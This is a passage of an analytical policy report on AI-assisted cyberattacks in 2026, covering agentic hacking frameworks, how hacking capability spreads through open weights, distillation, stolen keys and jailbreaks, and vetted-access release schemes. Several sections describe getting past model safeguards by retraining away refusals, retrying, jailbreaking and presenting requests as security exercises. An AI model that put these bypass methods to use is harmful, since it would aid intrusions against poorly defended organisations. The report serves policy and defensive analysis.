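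CISA then published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, dates to 30 November. CISA was responding to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Its advice, nearly all of which would have been sensible five years ago, was that organisations should expose fewer systems to the internet, install updates promptly, use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and rehearse their response to an attack.

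The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), extended the warning from ARTEX to the whole class of frameworks and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It also recommended that organisations automate revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, because waiting for a person to approve each step may take too long.

None of these warnings includes a total that outsiders could compare with earlier years. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI's December notice names no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Switzerland is a rare exception, but its five confirmed cases are too few to reveal a trend.

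### "Minimal technical expertise" and "no new capability"

The FBI and the NCSC seem to disagree about how the frameworks help attackers. In its November alert, the FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Eleven days later, the NCSC wrote that the tools the agents use "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. It said the frameworks help by working fast, searching exhaustively, learning immediately from failure, and costing little.

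The NCSC and the FBI disagree less than they seem to. The NCSC's remark about capability concerns the scanners and other programs that the agents run, most of which are common security software. The FBI was describing the framework, which chooses those programs, interprets the results and decides what to do next. The NCSC was also writing about typical attackers, whereas the FBI was writing about people with hardly any skill.

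CISA's position is close to the NCSC's. It wrote that the frameworks increase the number of organisations attackers can attack and the variety of routes they try, but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. In its post *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, TrustedSec, a security company that tests clients' defences, similarly attributes the frameworks' success to persistence and the number of attempts.

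AI agents can help a beginner a great deal even when they do nothing new. The FBI's December notice describes agents that combine several minor configuration errors until they have administrator control. Each error may be well known, and a competent attacker could find the same combination in a day or two, but a beginner might never find it.

The FBI's claim about novices is plausible, but the cases in its alert don't demonstrate it. The alert highlights two campaigns. Experienced, state-aligned hackers carried out the ConnectWise attack, and the public doesn't know how skilled the South Korean attackers were. The three-hour figure also seems to describe the experienced group, because the FBI cites the same source for it as for the ConnectWise case, and Microsoft reported the same figure for Storm-0940. Since the figure appears directly before the sentence about minimal expertise, a reader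 could easily think that novices had broken into organisations in three hours.

Laboratory tests support the claim better. RAND's follow-up study found that an agent could complete the study's attack challenges from simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. This result and the free availability of ARTEX make it likely that some low-skilled people can now carry out intrusions they could not have managed before, at least against badly protected organisations.

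The NCSC's account supports that last restriction, since the agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. If so, a novice with ARTEX is mostly a danger to organisations that have neglected basic security, though there are a great many of them. The agencies could still disagree about how much beginners will be able to do. A documented case of an unskilled person using a framework to break into a well-run network would be hard to reconcile with the NCSC's emphasis on familiar weaknesses. If investigators found that nearly all the operators were experienced, the FBI's emphasis on novices would look misplaced.

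### How skilled the attackers were

Most of the groups that investigators have named are experienced. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six that used the ARTEX framework to "accelerate their existing workflows". Four are Chinese or North Korean state-sponsored groups, according to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The others are Storm-0940 and the financially motivated Storm-3358. Cisco Talos found that ARTEX's users were largely criminals seeking money and groups linked to China.

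A list of the named groups using ARTEX is poor evidence of whether beginners use it too, or how many do. Investigators identify a group by connecting a new attack to earlier ones through shared servers, habits or choice of victims, and a person who started last month has no earlier attacks to connect. Microsoft also has good reason to concentrate on Salt Typhoon, one of China's best-known hacking groups, and much less reason to write about a teenager who broke into a dental practice.

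The technical traces don't establish whether an attacker was skilled either, because the software makes most of the decisions no matter who runs it. Some attackers left the word "artex" in their traffic or file names, which looks amateurish, but a professional who expects to finish in three hours may not care.

The operator's instructions would be better evidence of skill. Someone who types only a company's name and asks for its customer data is relying on the software for nearly everything, but an operator who points the agent towards a particular weakness is contributing knowledge. Investigators who obtain an attacker's server may have these instructions. Counting how many operators gave expert guidance, even from a few dozen servers, would be more useful for judging the role of low-skilled actors than the count of 8,427 consoles.

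AI companies have similar records for their own users, and Anthropic used its records to assess the ransomware seller in 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to do the same for ARTEX, because most of the attackers whose installations the FBI described were using DeepSeek's models, so their requests never reached either company.

### Unseen attacks and attacks that would have happened anyway

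Investigators are more likely to find noisy attacks than quiet ones. The NCSC says the current frameworks are easy to detect because they try so many things in a short time, and warns that later ones may be quieter. Many small organisations don't keep useful logs, so even a noisy attack on them may go unrecorded. A beginner who asks a chatbot for advice and types the commands by hand leaves the same traces as any other slow, clumsy attacker, so the attack probably won't be counted in statistics on AI-assisted attacks.

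Errors can also inflate the count. Ordinary scripts produced fast, repetitive traffic before AI agents existed, so an investigator who has just read about ARTEX may mistake a script for an agent. Publicity can increase accurate reports too, because victims and responders find more cases once they know what to look for. This may explain some of the marked rise that the NCSC reported, but probably not all of it, because investigators in several countries have found ARTEX itself in use.

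Even with a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks, investigators wouldn't know how many would have happened without AI. Suppose fifty criminals each break into one company a month, and all of them switch to ARTEX. AI-assisted break-ins rise from zero to fifty a month, but there are no additional victims. If instead only ten of them switch, and each of the ten now breaks into five companies a month, there are again fifty AI-assisted break-ins, but forty of the victims would otherwise have escaped.

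For an established group, investigators could estimate the difference ARTEX makes by comparing the group's record before and after adopting it. Storm-0940 is a good candidate because it kept its methods and had started using ARTEX by September 2026. If Microsoft published how many organisations the group broke into each month since 2021, outsiders could at least see whether the number jumped. This comparison would measure how much AI helps experienced hackers. People who had never attacked anyone before using ARTEX have no earlier record, so investigators would have to find them and learn what they could do without it, most likely after an arrest.

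## How hacking capability spreads beyond its first holders

The people behind the ARTEX attacks mostly used cheap Chinese models and a framework that anyone could download. They didn't need the most capable model available at the time. Hacking ability that starts with one AI company, spy agency or skilled programmer can reach beginners through several channels, some taking months and others only hours.

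| Channel | What spreads | To whom | How fast | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | A whole model | Anyone | Months behind the best closed models | The developer, before release |
| Distillation | Part of a model's skill | Rival AI companies, then their users | Weeks to months | The provider of the stronger model |
| Theft of weights | A whole model, without safeguards | Probably states first | As soon as the thief has the files | The company that holds the weights |
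| Misused access to hosted models | Temporary use of a model | Anyone who buys or steals access | At once | The provider and the account's owner |
| Tools and criminal services | Experts' work in a form others can run | Customers, then anyone | Days to weeks | Code-sharing sites and police, partly |
| Published fixes | Clues to a flaw | Anyone who can interpret them | Hours to days | Software makers, and users who update |

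### Why safeguards don't survive the release of weights

A developer can't monitor a downloaded copy of its model, ban the people who use it or repair a safeguard that fails. Refusal training stays in the downloaded copy because it changes the weights themselves, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI paper from the summer of 2026, says that further training often reverses refusal training easily.

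Many users could get past a model's safeguards without retraining it or finding an altered copy. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the researchers simply tried again a few times. In the month the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, criminals were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its successor's safeguards 64–100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest, and its tests of similar models also met little resistance.

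Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect the version that Z.ai hosts, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

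Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, tried a more lasting measure. It reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Users can't unlock a skill that the model never learned, but a determined group could probably train much of it back in, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wants its model to do well. It is also unclear how much ability Moonshot removed, since early benchmark results suggested that K3.1 Pro might still be better than GLM-5.3 at turning security fixes into exploits.

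### Who can still intervene after release

Leading open models are easier to download than to run. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, it would take up about three terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people will therefore rent such a model from a company that runs it, and that company could refuse or report them.

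So far, refusals by model providers seem to offer little protection. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that when researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on web browsers, no provider, including Z.ai, refused a request. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and a criminal could do the same. An attacker refused by one provider can also switch to another, perhaps in a different country, because they all offer the same weights.

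Attackers may not need rented computers for long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less. If that holds for hacking, someone could run an equivalent of Mythos Preview at home by about April 2027, and nobody else would see the requests.

Price matters more for now. A long run on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4-Pro on tasks that both always solved. An attacker who plans to target hundreds of organisations may well prefer the weaker model.

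The same features make open models useful to defenders, who can run them on private systems without sending sensitive data to anyone. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools too. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, because a security company can adopt a new model about as quickly as a criminal, while a hospital may take years to replace its old equipment. The hospital's situation matters most for attacks by beginners, who depend on victims with weak defences.

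### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that an open model matches, then counting the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the tests they use.

The best open models are three or four months behind the best closed models in general ability. Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

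Open models are further behind closed ones on hacking. AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI is less confident in the result from its ranges, the simulated networks used for tests like The Last Ones, because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

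CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It judged the model probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the leading closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, or choose training methods that happen to raise those scores. A criminal's target is more like a private test, because the model hasn't been trained on it.

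When models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier could handle tasks just over half as long as the frontier model could, and a model seven months behind could handle tasks about a third as long.

### Dating an open equivalent of Mythos Preview

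Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Adding a lag to that date gives a forecast of when anyone could download a similar model. The last column gives the equivalent forecast for GPT-6 Astra, which beat AISI's hardest cyber range.

| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Equivalent of Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Equivalent of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Newest estimate of general ability | July 2026 | December 2026 |
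| 4 months | Short end of AISI's 2026 cyber estimate | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| 7 months | Long end of the same estimate | November 2026 | April 2027 |
| 10 months | Long end of AISI's 2025 cyber estimate | February 2027 | July 2027 |

Fasano and colleagues said in September that open models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and with the two-week delay its weights would have come out around 28 August, less than five months after Mythos Preview. That is close to the short end of AISI's range. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes GLM-5.3's results as near Mythos Preview's, so they were somewhat lower.

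Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 does not yet match Mythos Preview at carrying out whole intrusions. In tests by Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Mythos Preview had finished 29.2% of its runs on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of attempts at each scenario, GLM-5.3 finished at most 23% of its runs. It probably finished far fewer, because one success was enough to count a scenario as completed.

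Barry's estimate supports the same conclusion. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August release was January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

The shorter lag estimate was about right for writing exploits, but the longer one seems more accurate for running an attack from start to finish. Low-skilled attackers have more to gain from help with running a whole attack, because they get stuck partway through an intrusion. Kimi K3.1 Pro might be the first open model to match Mythos Preview at both, depending on how much Moonshot removed.

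The dates for GPT-6 Astra are less certain. AISI warned that its measured lag can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and GPT-6 Astra made another such jump. A developer may also have a model for months before announcing it, so the actual lag between the leading laboratory and the public could be longer than any of these figures.

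### Distillation

Some of the skill in open models may come from closed ones through distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. The company gets only the answers, not the stronger model's weights, so distilling a model that refuses to discuss hacking directly transfers little knowledge of hacking. But planning long tasks, using software tools and debugging code are also useful in an intrusion, and a provider has no reason to refuse requests for those.

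On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that these Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from the models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the advisory lists which American models each company allegedly targeted.

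If the agencies are right, distillation can be very quick. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot had said it would release K3's weights at the end of July, about seven weeks later.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later, which could explain why Sonnet 4.5 is on the list but not the stated dates. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to treat the lists cautiously.

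The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research method. They object to its scale, the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

Sources disagree more about how much distillation explains. The agencies treat it as central to the progress of all six companies, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains Z.ai's model more simply by saying the company is very good at its work. The research behind Z.ai's GLM series goes back to 2021.

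A few billion tokens of good distilled examples could matter a lot in the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and act, even if they are a tiny share of all its training data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But most training text teaches general knowledge and language, and the later stages use far less data.

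American officials also argued, in a White House memorandum of April 2026, that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The difference between public and private benchmarks gives the memorandum some support. But if the memorandum is right, the gap has narrowed less than it seems, so there is less narrowing for distillation to explain.

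GLM-5.3's hacking ability seems most likely to have come partly from distillation and partly from Z.ai's own training. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have struggled to collect millions of its answers. Axios reports that Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. But the agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and that model was nearly as strong at hacking as Mythos Preview.

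The providers of the stronger models are best placed to interrupt distillation. The agencies advised them to watch for accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, to share information with each other and with cloud companies, and to subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. Worsening answers could harm honest customers who resemble distillers, and those customers might never find out why it happened. If American companies carry out the advice effectively, they will also learn how much distillation matters. If the lag behind their models grew from a few months to a year, that would suggest distillation had been the main reason it was so short.

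### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the whole model at once and can train away its refusals. There seems to be no public case of an attacker using stolen frontier weights, but weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the files on a public forum. LLaMA posed no danger to anyone's network, but a similar leak today could.

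State intelligence services are the most likely to steal an AI model, because they have the skill to take it and the computers to run it. A state would have good reasons to keep the model to itself, so the theft might not help unskilled attackers. The wider risk would come from a second leak, or from a thief who published the model's files to get attention.

The company holding a model's weights has the best chance of preventing their theft. Large models are slightly harder to steal over a network, because three terabytes take nearly three days to send at 100 megabits per second, and a company that limits outgoing traffic may notice the transfer. An insider could avoid the network altogether by copying the files to a portable drive. Once the files are public, nobody can recall them, which is why some governments have considered controls on model weights.

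### Stolen keys, resellers and jailbreaks

Attackers can also use a closed model on the provider's own computers. This gives them access to the newest public model on the day it is released, but only until someone cuts them off.

Programs usually access a hosted model with an API key, a long code that identifies the customer to bill. People who use a website have a session token instead, which the browser stores to show that they have signed in. Someone who copies the token can often get in without the password or the extra sign-in code. According to Okta, criminals collect such secrets with infostealers, malicious programs that search an infected computer for saved logins, and sell the results in bundles called logs.

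Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examines one bundle of stolen credentials, which came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. Okta, which sells sign-in security, found thousands of valid session tokens for large technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys. The bundle shows that a buyer needs no hacking skill to obtain access in somebody else's name. However, many of the tokens may open ordinary email accounts unrelated to AI, and one bundle can't show how large the market is.

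Resellers pass customers' requests to a hosted model through their own accounts, so the provider sees the reseller and not the person asking. The American agencies describe a grey market of such proxies, known as "transfer stations", which Chinese AI companies use to get around regional restrictions. In November the NCSC named illegal resellers among the reasons attacks had become cheaper, so criminals evidently buy from similar businesses. Banning a reseller cuts off all its customers at once, but a well-organised reseller can automatically switch them to other accounts.

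A stolen key hides the user and sends the bill to somebody else, but the model's safeguards still apply, so the user needs a jailbreak if the model refuses. Jailbreaks spread easily because many are text that a beginner can copy. But they are easier to stop than an altered open model, because a provider can block a known jailbreak for every user at once. The most valuable account to steal would belong to an approved security professional, whose version of the model refuses fewer requests.

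One of the ARTEX operations that Amazon uncovered used stolen keys to pay for stealing more keys. Amazon called the scheme "self-sustaining", according to Greig. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, says the company's decoy systems caught requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Some of the requests contained the agents' working memory from real campaigns.

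Whether a scheme like this grows depends on how much the thief can spend on each key before someone cancels it. Suppose, for illustration, that the agents find one new working key for every $100 of computing. If the thief can spend $200 on a typical key, each key leads to two more, and the operation doubles with every round. If a spending limit stops the thief at $50, each key leads to half a new key on average, and the operation shrinks until the thief has to pay for it. An account owner who sets a low limit therefore protects other people too.

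Some attackers open accounts with commercial AI services. In early 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal who used several of these services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect the edge of company networks, in over 55 countries. Amazon presented the case as an example of AI helping "even unsophisticated threat actors". The case is some of the better evidence that hosted models have helped low-skilled attackers at scale, although Amazon judged the attacker's skill from the traces of the attack. Because the attacker used several services, no single provider saw the whole campaign.

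### Ready-made tools and criminal services

A beginner can also buy or download the results of someone else's skilled work. Criminals have specialised for years. Some break into networks and sell the access, often to buyers who never learn how the seller got in. Others write ransomware and rent it out, usually for a share of each ransom. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a "dark economy" of access brokers, payment services and weapons marketplaces that supports both criminals and groups with ties to states.

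Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, and that private AI agents could change it by helping with many tasks at once. If the agents run on an open model, the criminals' requests never reach a company that might report them. AI could make specialists more productive, so that beginners pay less for better tools. It could also let beginners do without some specialists. For example, a person who buys access to a company's network and hands it to an agentic framework no longer needs a partner who knows how to move through it.

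These tools are hard to withdraw. Police can arrest a seller or seize the servers behind a rental service, which at least stops updates and customer support. A code-sharing site can delete a free tool, but as the ARTEX case showed, other people will already have copies.

### EternalBlue as a precedent

The best-known leak of an expert hacking tool is that of EternalBlue, which the NSA developed to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in 2017.

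| Date in 2017 | Event | Days from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix | 31 before |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 28 after |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 74 after |

WannaCry was ransomware that copied itself from one computer to the next. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya began with a malicious update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread through the networks of multinational companies. It damaged data beyond recovery, and the White House put the cost at about $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to spread, so it reached some machines whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix.

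The case shows how little time defenders can have after a leak. Organisations had almost two months to install the fix before WannaCry, and many had not. Once a tool leaks, its original owner also cannot control how others use it. The NSA built EternalBlue for spying, and others used it in attacks that shut down hospitals and shipping terminals.

The EternalBlue leak is weak evidence about low-skilled attackers. The United States and Britain blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russian military intelligence, both of which had skilled programmers who built the exploit into much larger malware. Beginners benefited less visibly, when developers added EternalBlue to Metasploit, a free penetration-testing tool, within weeks of the leak.

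The analogy between EternalBlue and AI models fails most clearly on defence. EternalBlue depended on one flaw, so a computer with Microsoft's fix was safe from it. No update can protect a company from a leaked model, because the model, like a trained hacker, can look for another weakness even after the company has fixed hundreds.

In other ways a model is less dangerous than EternalBlue was. The exploit was small, cost nothing to run and worked in much the same way each time, so WannaCry could spread quickly without anyone guiding it. A model needs expensive computers and may fail. It can also help defenders find flaws to fix, whereas EternalBlue was useful to them for little more than testing whether they had installed one update.

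### What a published fix reveals

Microsoft's March 2017 fix revealed information about the flaw even before the leak, as every security fix does. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the changed lines show roughly where the flaw was. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one didn't, the old version probably mishandles long messages. Someone who works this out can attack everyone who hasn't updated.

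Turning a software fix into a working exploit used to require an expert, especially if the source code was secret and the attacker had to reconstruct it from the finished program. Anthropic believes the main obstacle was a shortage of people with that skill, and reports that frontier models have largely removed it. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built them from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code, and each of the Windows exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

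Open models can now do some of this too. Ament and colleagues studied the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so outsiders can read a fix before users receive it. GLM-5.3, an open model, used such fixes to build web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

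Ament and colleagues designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. A beginner would have struggled to build that environment. However, a criminal who could build it might sell the finished setup, and each later attack would cost the buyer little more than the computing.

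To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 combined the flaw it had learned about from the fix with a second, unpublished one. Mozilla closed the second flaw on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it, so the same approach should now be harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing, but the researchers think better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

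Software makers can shorten the gap between a fix becoming public and users receiving it by keeping the fix private until they release the update, though this is awkward for projects whose volunteers review each other's code in public. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, so a week would still give it time for several attempts.

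## Limiting powerful models to vetted users

The provider of a hosted model can choose who uses it, but nobody can do so once a model's weights are public. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government began using this control to keep the strongest hacking abilities from most people. Their main method is vetted access, in which only users whose identity and purpose have been checked by the provider or a government can use a capable model.

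### How staged release works

A full staged release has four steps, though companies often merge or skip some.

1. The developer tests the model's hacking ability before release, sometimes with a government's help.
2. Selected defenders get the model first. They may be software makers, security companies or operators of essential services, and they use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.
3. The public gets a version with safeguards.
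4. Users who pass a check can use functions that the public version refuses, such as writing exploits.

The fourth step addresses the problem, described by Hamin and Scott, that a hacker's requests look much like an honest user's. A provider that knows who its users are can help penetration testers without also helping criminals.

Low-skilled attackers can't use a model while only selected defenders have access to it. Once a public version is released, a jailbreak or a stolen account may be enough to let them misuse it. Vetting should exclude beginners more reliably than skilled criminals, because beginners have no security job or published research to show.

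### The companies' own programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Partners later received the updated version that did better on AISI's cyber ranges. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of a stronger model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's safeguards sent some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, so an honest user whose question looked suspicious still got some help.

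OpenAI had started earlier and vetted individuals as well as organisations. It launched its programme on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explained that models could now work on their own for hours or even days. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests. Analysts can use it to work out what a program does without the source code, which helps them study malware, but attackers can use the same technique to look for flaws. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI was widening the programme from a small pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals apply on a website and companies through an OpenAI representative, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*.

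In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a similar version of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of them had been struggling with refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Their complaints suggest that the public safeguards were strict enough to hinder defensive work, but don't show whether the safeguards stopped many attackers.

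### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The companies designed these programmes themselves, but by early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper too, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to prepare two things in consultation with other officials.

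One was a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its own model's results.

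The other was a voluntary framework for cooperating with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to the other trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners have the model to themselves, so the public could wait longer than 30 days, although many descriptions of the order imply that public release comes right after the government's access. An unsigned draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary.

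The order also states that this part does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. A legal commentary from Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new law from Congress.

A developer that declines to cooperate can still have its model labelled a covered frontier model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs a technology think tank, as objecting that this labelling "isn't voluntary at all". He is right about the text, but the label has little force by itself because the order attaches no legal duty to it. The NSA can also assess any model it can buy or download, but it would struggle to assess an unreleased one if the company refused to hand it over.

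The choice of the NSA is more contentious. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that an intelligence agency makes the decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA probably knows more than any civilian agency about how capable attackers work. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and could use a powerful hacking model against targets that had not yet seen it. The order calls for restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but doesn't specify them.

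### Washington's request on GPT-5.6

In late June, before officials had finished the framework, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly only that the companies' participation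 "has been shared with the government".

It is unclear how the White House decided which customers to approve. OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of the process, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks PYMNTS quotes from Politico.

According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days. Reporters wrote that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying OpenAI had never needed permission.

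### After the 60-day deadline

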